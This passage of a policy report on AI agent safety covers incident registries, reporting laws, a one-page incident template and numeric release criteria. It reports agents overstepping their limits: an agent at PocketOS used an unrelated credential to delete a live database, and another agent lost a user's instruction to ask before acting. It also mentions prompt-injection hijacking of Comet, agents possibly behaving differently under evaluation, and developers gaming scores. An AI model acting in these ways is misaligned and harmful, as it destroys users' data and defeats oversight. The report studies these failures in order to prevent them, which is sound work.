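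No one can calculate a failure rate from the registry, because nobody knows how many tasks agents did in those years or how many failures stayed private. The registry's contents also depend on who publishes. Kumar and colleagues' main group consists of 336 records of generative systems that took the action themselves, and 24 percent of these records involved real harm. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records. Without that site, the share involving real harm is 31 percent, and without the ten largest sources it is 40 percent.

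In the same group, real harm appears in 8 percent of the records for simple assistants and 54 percent of those for fully autonomous agents, a difference that could easily mislead someone about autonomy.

| Records with real harm | Assistants | Fully autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in real use | 2 of 3 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 4 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Reported security flaw | 1 of 57 | 1 of 20 |
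| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Most of that gap arises because the records include many assistant flaws that researchers published, few of which had hurt anyone. Greater autonomy may well be more dangerous, but we can't tell from these numbers.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could affect what they collect. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check wasn't independent.

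The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases built from 62 attacks and 17 tools a user might give an agent. In every case, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads. None of the cases tests whether an agent does damage without an attacker, and they cover only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system. This isn't a flaw in InjecAgent, which was designed to test attacks, but an agent that resisted all of them could still delete the corrected invoices.

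Kumar and colleagues suggest filling the gap by varying the workload, the state of the system, the permissions and the means of recovery, with no attacker involved. For a mail agent, a team could use an enormous inbox, a folder that links to another location, a password that grants too much access and a failed backup. Each of these has already caused or worsened a real incident.

### Who must report a deleted archive

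Most of the new AI laws don't require anyone to tell a regulator if an agent deletes a small firm's archive or spends $2,000 on the wrong flight.

| Rule | Who it covers | Would it cover the archive or the flight? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents with high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring, or for certain regulated products | Not with an ordinary mail agent |
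| EU AI Act, serious incidents with the most powerful models | The model's developer | Almost certainly not |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | No |
| Federal Trade Commission demands | Companies that receive one | Only if the commission asks for such records |

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, so the loss of a business's only archive might qualify. But the duty to report such incidents applies to high-risk systems, and a general agent for mail and files usually isn't one. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. Until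 those requirements apply, the reporting duty may have little practical effect.

European privacy law may require businesses to report more of these failures, since it treats the accidental loss or disclosure of personal data as a breach. A misdirected salary list would probably qualify, and the archive might if it held customers' details, but the flight would not.

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law focuses on catastrophes, such as one event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It also covers some lesser events that signal such dangers, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. The RAISE Act, due to take effect on January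 1, 2027, has a similar focus but sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

In a year, the hypothetical agent could destroy $104 million worth of data and work without triggering either law, because the damage is spread across 52,000 separate incidents. This limit is reasonable for laws about catastrophes, but it leaves ordinary agent errors to the companies' discretion.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, among other things. These demands could uncover ordinary errors that no reporting law covers. But they apply only to particular companies, set no monthly deadline and create no public database, and they can only obtain records that the companies kept.

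### A one-page incident report

A company can keep good records without waiting for a law. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three groups.

- System factors come from how the company built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear request, a hostile email or a tool with too much power.
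- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

The form below follows their framework and adds rows for severity, safeguards, earlier cases and exposure. PocketOS is a good case to try it on because much of the chain of events is public.

| Field | PocketOS, April 2026 |
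|---|---|
| Product and model | Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. *Needed from Cursor: exact version and settings* |
| Task | Routine work on the company's software. *Needed from PocketOS: exact request* |
| Tools and powers | Access to the company's files, and a Railway token that could delete volumes |
| What the agent did | Met a problem with a credential, found the token in an unrelated file, and deleted a volume with one request |
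| Harm | Live database and attached backups deleted; 30-hour outage; data recovered two days later |
| Third parties | Car rental companies and their customers |
| Severity class | 3 as things turned out; 4 if the data had stayed lost |
| System factors | Cursor let the request through. *Needed from Cursor: which checks it ran* |
| Contextual factors | Token too powerful; no confirmation at Railway; backups kept inside the volume |
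| Cognitive errors | Decision: tried to fix a credential by deleting a volume. Understanding: may not have recognized the live database |
| Safeguards | Railway's 48-hour undo covered its dashboard but not requests from programs |
| Earlier cases | Another Railway customer lost a volume the same way on April 13 |
| Exposure | *Needed from Cursor: number of tasks, and how many involved deletion* |
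| Evidence to keep | *Needed from Cursor and Anthropic: log of every tool call, the model's written reasoning, recent changes to either product* |
| Fix | Railway extended the 48 hours to every deletion |

PocketOS or Railway was responsible for fixing most of the contextual factors, while the missing evidence would have to come mainly from Cursor and Anthropic, so no single company could fill in the whole page. A shared incident number would help the companies combine what they know and keep one event from appearing in a database as three separate events.

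The log of tool calls shows what the agent did. The model's written reasoning is useful evidence of why it did it, but not conclusive, because the reasoning doesn't always match what led the model to act. An apology the agent writes afterwards is even weaker evidence.

An agent's log may be deleted before anyone asks for it. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If users take four weeks on average to notice a lost file, they will notice about a third of losses more than 30 days later. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that even this may be too short when an attacker works slowly.

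Keeping everything for years would create a privacy problem. A company could instead keep a short record of only the irreversible actions for longer than the rest, listing the time, the tool, the item affected and whether the user approved the action. At the earlier estimate of three such actions a week, that comes to about 156 lines per user per year.

For attacks on agents, Pustozerova and colleagues would also record what the agent writes to its memory and reads back. The same record would help with ordinary failures. In Summer Yue's case, it would have shown when the summary dropped her instruction to ask first.

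The 23 experts they consulted also warned that the reports could leak private data, and that attackers might target the system that stores them. A PocketOS report should therefore describe what the token allowed, but leave out the token itself.

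## Release criteria and how they apply to real products

After a company has tested its agent, planned the release stages and arranged to log failures, it still has to decide whether the results are good enough. Setting that standard is easier before the results arrive, because by launch week a rival may have released something similar, adding pressure to launch. A release criterion is a condition, with a stated measure and threshold, that the agent must meet before release. "Testers reported few problems" isn't a criterion, because it doesn't specify how many problems are acceptable or how thoroughly the testers looked.

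### What others ask for

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from an isolated pilot to real work, though they don't propose what those scores should be. They would demand more of an agent that acts alone. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestion before using it, so an inconsistent assistant is mostly a nuisance, but nobody reviews a refund before a customer service agent pays it. An agent that gets 90 percent of tasks right and fails unpredictably at the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

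UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, calls for a safety case. This is the developer's written argument that the product is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim, and an independent assessor reviews it. For the invented agent, one claim might be that users can recover any file the agent wrongly deletes. The evidence could include a test that restored 3,000 files, and a good assessor would object that some users will notice a deletion only after the 30 days are up. This process is good at exposing gaps in an argument, but UL 4600 doesn't set how safe a product has to be, so a developer can still choose a lax target.

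In January 2026, Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a guide for organizations that use agents, and revised it in May. The guide lists factors that make an agent riskier, such as access to sensitive data, freedom to choose its own steps, and actions that are hard to reverse. For example, an agent can't take back an email to a customer, though it can easily reschedule a meeting it put on the wrong day.

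One of the guide's examples comes from Dayos, a company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Handle them without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
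| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | Nothing |

Sorting by action is sensible, and Dayos's agent lost little usefulness as a result. But an action can be put in the wrong category. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, yet resetting a password for an impostor could let an attacker into the company, and a second reset wouldn't undo what the attacker had read.

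IMDA also recommends repeated tests on varied data and a gradual rollout. Singapore's government technology agency, for example, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools, and is now extending them to other agencies. The published account describes lessons from the first phase but does not give an error rate that the agents had to meet before the second phase. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says that IMDA is developing guidelines for testing agents, which may provide more detail.

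Cybersecurity agencies are more cautious. On May 1, 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States issued joint guidance (CISA, 2026), titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They want people to approve any action that would do great harm or be hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. They also advise organizations to widen access gradually and reduce it after failures.

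A business that followed this literally could hardly connect an agent to anyone's mail, because most mailboxes contain something sensitive, such as a contract or a password-reset link. That seems too strict for a mail agent with a good undo feature. But the six agencies are cautious because current tests miss so much that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible".

The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In January it asked for comments on agent security, partly to inform future technical guidelines, according to the Federal Register (2026). In February it launched an initiative on how agents work together, prove their identity and stay secure, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Standards in these areas would help against hijacked agents, but an agent with a valid identity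 can still make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder.

None of these documents is binding in itself. Compliance with Singapore's guide is voluntary, although organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The six agencies only make recommendations, and a company must follow UL 4600 only if a law or a contract requires it. None of the documents sets a maximum error rate for agents, so a company could follow all of them and still not know whether one destructive error per 20,000 tasks is acceptable.

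### A checklist with numbers

The checklist below combines these proposals with the testing, staging and reporting methods from earlier sections. The combination is new, and no standards body has adopted it. The thresholds suit a consumer agent that handles mail and files, and other products would need different ones.

| Criterion | Measure and threshold | Evidence | Usual way to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
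| 1. The company has listed and limited the failures | Every tool, folder and password within reach has a worst case and a limit outside the model; no known route to a class 4 loss is open | The list, and failed attempts to break each limit in the finished product | Counting an instruction to the model as a limit |
| 2. The agent is reliable over repeated runs | At least 90% of tasks succeed in all five runs, or 70% if a user reviews the work before it takes effect | Results for each task, using new tasks | Reporting the best of five runs, or dropping hard tasks as "broken" |
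| 3. Errors stay below a limit for each severity class | 95% upper bound of one setback per 1,000 tasks and one serious loss per 20,000 | Number of tasks, number of errors, and the mix of tasks | Testing only small, tidy mailboxes |
| 4. Ordinary users can supervise it | Users refuse at least the share of planted errors that the company relies on, at the low end of the 95% interval | A trial with people like the expected users, late in their use of the product | Testing employees, or planting errors that nobody could miss |
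| 5. Stages and stop conditions exist in advance | Limits on users and tasks, and conditions for stopping and restarting, all dated before the first user joins | The dated plan, and a record of every stop | Choosing the condition after seeing the results |
| 6. The company compensates losses | It pays all proven class 3 and 4 losses within 30 days, including those of third parties | A promise in the terms, money set aside, and claims paid | Paying in account credit, or capping claims at $100 |
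| 7. The company logs and publishes failures | Monthly errors per task in each class; logs that explain at least 95% of planted errors | The published figures, and an outside audit of the logs | Publishing the errors without the number of tasks |
| 8. A named person can refuse the release | One person whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date; anyone who overrules them must give written reasons | The signature, and any past refusals | A committee in which nobody has the final word |

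Some of these thresholds are arbitrary, including the 90 percent, but the limit on serious losses has a simple basis. At one error per 20,000 tasks and $2,000 per error, users lose an average of 10 cents per task. If the agent saves two minutes per task and users value their time at only $3 an hour, they also gain 10 cents. At any higher error rate, users as a group would lose more than they gain. Someone who values the time at $15 an hour should accept one error per 4,000 tasks. Debating how much users value their time is much more useful than debating whether an agent is "sufficiently safe".

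An agent slightly above the limit is hardly worse than one slightly below it, so a company could still release an agent that narrowly fails, but with fewer powers. The company shouldn't change the limit after seeing the result, though, because under pressure to launch it will nearly always raise the limit.

Gaming is a more serious problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues warn that a developer could improve an agent's scores without fixing the underlying failures, then use those scores as an excuse to release it too early. Several criteria in the checklist make gaming harder because gaming one can mean failing another. For example, an agent that refuses most jobs will make few destructive errors, but it will fail the test of repeated runs.

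The company should also compare its tests with the first stage of real use. If destructive errors are five times as common in use as in testing, the tests were misleading, perhaps because someone chose easy tasks or the simulated mailboxes were unrealistic. The comparison would also help if agents behave differently during an evaluation, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn might happen. A company could still falsify its logs, but it would have to invent specific numbers, which a regulator can check more easily than a claim of "extensive testing".

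### Running the invented agent through the list

The team behind the hypothetical mail and file agent tests it on 126,000 simulated tasks. The agent makes six destructive errors and fails criterion 3, which allows at most two in a test of this size. The upper bound on its rate of destructive errors is one per 10,600 tasks, almost twice the limit.

The company adds the 30-day undo, blocks the agent from sending attachments to new addresses, and sets aside $50,000 to compensate the first 500 users and any third parties.

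| Criterion | First attempt | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits | Fail: one deletion could destroy a firm's only records | Pass |
| 2. Repeated runs | Pass: 184 of 200 tasks succeed five times out of five (92%) | Pass |
| 3. Error limits | Fail: up to one serious loss per 10,600 tasks | Pass: up to one permanent loss per 41,000 |
| 4. Supervision | Fail: the company relied on users to catch half of the errors, and they caught 30% | Pass: it no longer relies on them |
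| 5. Stages | Pass: 500 users for six weeks, with a pause after one permanent loss | Pass |
| 6. Compensation | Fail: only a $20 refund | Pass |
| 7. Failure reports | Pass | Pass |
| 8. Named person | Refuses | Signs for 500 users |

The undo works outside the model, so the team can adjust its existing test result. If 26 percent of errors still can't be undone, as estimated earlier, the bound improves to about one in 41,000. The agent would still pass if the undo reversed only 47 percent of errors instead of 74 percent.

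Over six weeks with 500 users, the company should expect less than one permanent loss and about $2,200 in compensation. Even if permanent losses were ten times as common as expected, the $50,000 would probably cover them. There is a 54 percent chance that a permanent loss will pause the release, and the company should tell its investors this beforehand.

The person who signs has good reasons to stop at 500 users, because nobody has yet compared the simulated mailboxes with real ones or checked how many real users notice a deletion within 30 days. Money is less of an obstacle. With a million users, full compensation would cost about $720,000 a week, which the company could cover by charging each user about $3 more a month.

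A fair objection is that human assistants delete files too, and no employer makes a new one complete 126,000 test tasks. If a study found that assistants make one destructive error per 5,000 tasks, it would be unreasonable to reject an agent that makes one per 20,000 because it missed a stricter limit. The human rate should then become the threshold, but hardly anyone has measured it. Agents would still need stages, because a faulty update can affect a million users on the same day, while one assistant's bad habit affects one employer. Employers also use stages when they wait a few months before giving a new assistant the company's bank password.

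Delay also has a cost. If the agent is as good as it seems, a million users would gain $2 million a week from it and lose $720,000. Each week of waiting therefore costs them a net of nearly $1.3 million, or about $7.7 million over the six-week first stage.

But the losses all come from deleting, overwriting and sending. Suppose the tasks that need these powers provide a fifth of the agent's value, or $400,000 a week. Giving those powers to a million people would then cost them $720,000 a week and bring them $400,000 in benefits. The company could offer a version that only searches, labels and drafts to far more people, while testing the other powers on the first 500. It would have to run that version through the checklist separately, but would have much less to show. The one-fifth figure is a guess, and if these tasks provided more than 36 percent of the value, waiting would again cost more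 than it saved.

### ChatGPT agent and Comet

An outsider can apply the checklist to real products only through what companies publish. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can use websites for its user, to paying subscribers. Most of them got 40 requests a month. The same month, Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Comet was at first limited to subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and people with an invitation. Perplexity made it free for everyone in October.

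Staufer and colleagues examined both products for their index. They wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed that something didn't exist. Similarly, "not published" here means that the company may have met the criterion without telling anyone, while "not done" means that the product's design or terms show that the company didn't meet it.

| Criterion | ChatGPT agent, July to December 2025 | Comet, July to December 2025 |
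|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits | Partly published: it asks before sensitive steps such as checkout, and works on a separate virtual computer | Not done: an approval step like ChatGPT agent's. Not published: any isolation from the rest of the user's computer |
| 2. Repeated runs | Not published | Not published |
| 3. Error limits | Not published | Not published |
| 4. Supervision | Not published | Not published, and users couldn't easily step in during a task |
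| 5. Stages | Partly published: paying subscribers and a monthly limit, but no stop conditions | Partly published: a small group first, but no stop conditions |
| 6. Compensation | Not done: the terms exclude lost data | Not published |
| 7. Failure reports | Not published | Not published |
| 8. Named person | Partly published: a board committee under Zico Kolter can delay major model releases | Not published |

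Based on the public record, neither product met the release criteria, either at launch or at the end of 2025. ChatGPT agent came closer. OpenAI published a system card for it, a report on the system's risks and safety tests. According to Staufer and colleagues, the tests covered areas including harmful requests, attempts to get around the safeguards, made-up facts and help with weapons. These tests are important, and most companies published much less, but they don't show how often the agent buys the wrong thing or deletes something its user needs.

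ChatGPT agent also signs its requests to websites cryptographically, so a shop can tell that an order came from it. This makes it easier for third parties to report its errors. Perplexity's Comet, by contrast, didn't identify itself as an agent, and Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because of this.

Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, outside testing or benchmark results for the Comet agent. Perplexity did publish research on defending against instructions hidden in web pages, but during 2025 security researchers found several ways to hijack Comet, including some that took data from connected services. Perplexity may have tested Comet thoroughly and had good reasons to open it to everyone in October. But without a published stop condition, outsiders can't tell whether these flaws fell within a limit the company had set or whether it had set none.

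The two products are harder to judge as of December 2026 because the index stops at the end of 2025. OpenAI's current terms still exclude liability for lost data, so OpenAI fails criterion 6. OpenAI has also launched Dots, and the 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent is weak evidence about Dots.

A company's long silence about an agent's test results is some evidence that the results are bad or don't exist, because publishing existing results takes very little work. The company may have other reasons for silence, such as the risk that a published error rate will be used in a lawsuit. Someone who has to choose an agent today can reasonably keep it away from anything irreplaceable until the company publishes more.

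### What to keep if half is too expensive

*Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026), a review of comments sent to NIST, points out that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. The same is true of the checklist's costs. The table gives invented but plausible costs for the agent's first stage, assuming a week of staff time costs $3,000.

| Criterion | Cost | Main expense |
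|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits | $18,000 | Six weeks of work |
| 2. Repeated runs | $3,400 | People to check 1,000 results |
| 3. Error limits | $52,600 | Building realistic mailboxes |
| 4. Supervision | $30,000 | Paying 200 people $150 each |
| 5. Stages | $3,000 | One week of work |
| 6. Compensation | $2,200 | Expected claims; the rest of the $50,000 goes back to the company |
| 7. Failure reports | $12,000 | Four weeks of work |
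| 8. Named person | $3,000 | One week to read the results |
| Total | $124,200 | |

The total is about 12 cents per user with a million users, but almost $250 per user with 500. A start-up might not be able to afford this.

Half the money is enough for all the criteria except the two most expensive, error limits and supervision. The other six cost $41,600. The start-up would then know less about its agent, so it would have to accept two restrictions. It couldn't count users' approval as a safeguard, and it couldn't grow beyond 500 users until it had collected the missing evidence on errors from real use. Six weeks with those users would provide 60,000 tasks, about half as many as the simulated test, and the undo and the compensation fund would protect the people involved.

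If the start-up could keep only four criteria, it should keep limits, stages, compensation and failure reports. Limits and stages cap the damage even if the agent is much worse than anyone thinks. Compensation makes the company pay for its agent's errors, which gives it a reason to fix them and to choose a sensible release date. Without failure reports, the company wouldn't know when to stop or whom to pay. The named person would be worth keeping too, since naming one takes little effort, but someone has to sign the plan for the stages anyway.

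The requirements can grow with the number of users. A firm with 500 users can do only limited harm, and by the time it has 50,000 it should be able to pay to meet all the requirements. A large company that goes straight to a million users can do more harm and should already have the money, so it should meet them all before release.

Volunteers who publish an open-source agent can't meet all the criteria, since they have no fund for compensation and can't recall a release. A company that sells or hosts the agent should meet the remaining criteria, because it has paying customers and can switch the service off.

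People who install such an agent themselves have to provide most of the protection. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on a main computer that holds sensitive data, and suggests giving the agent its own accounts. It also recommends building an approval step into the system where possible, since an agent may lose an instruction to ask first, as Summer Yue's did.
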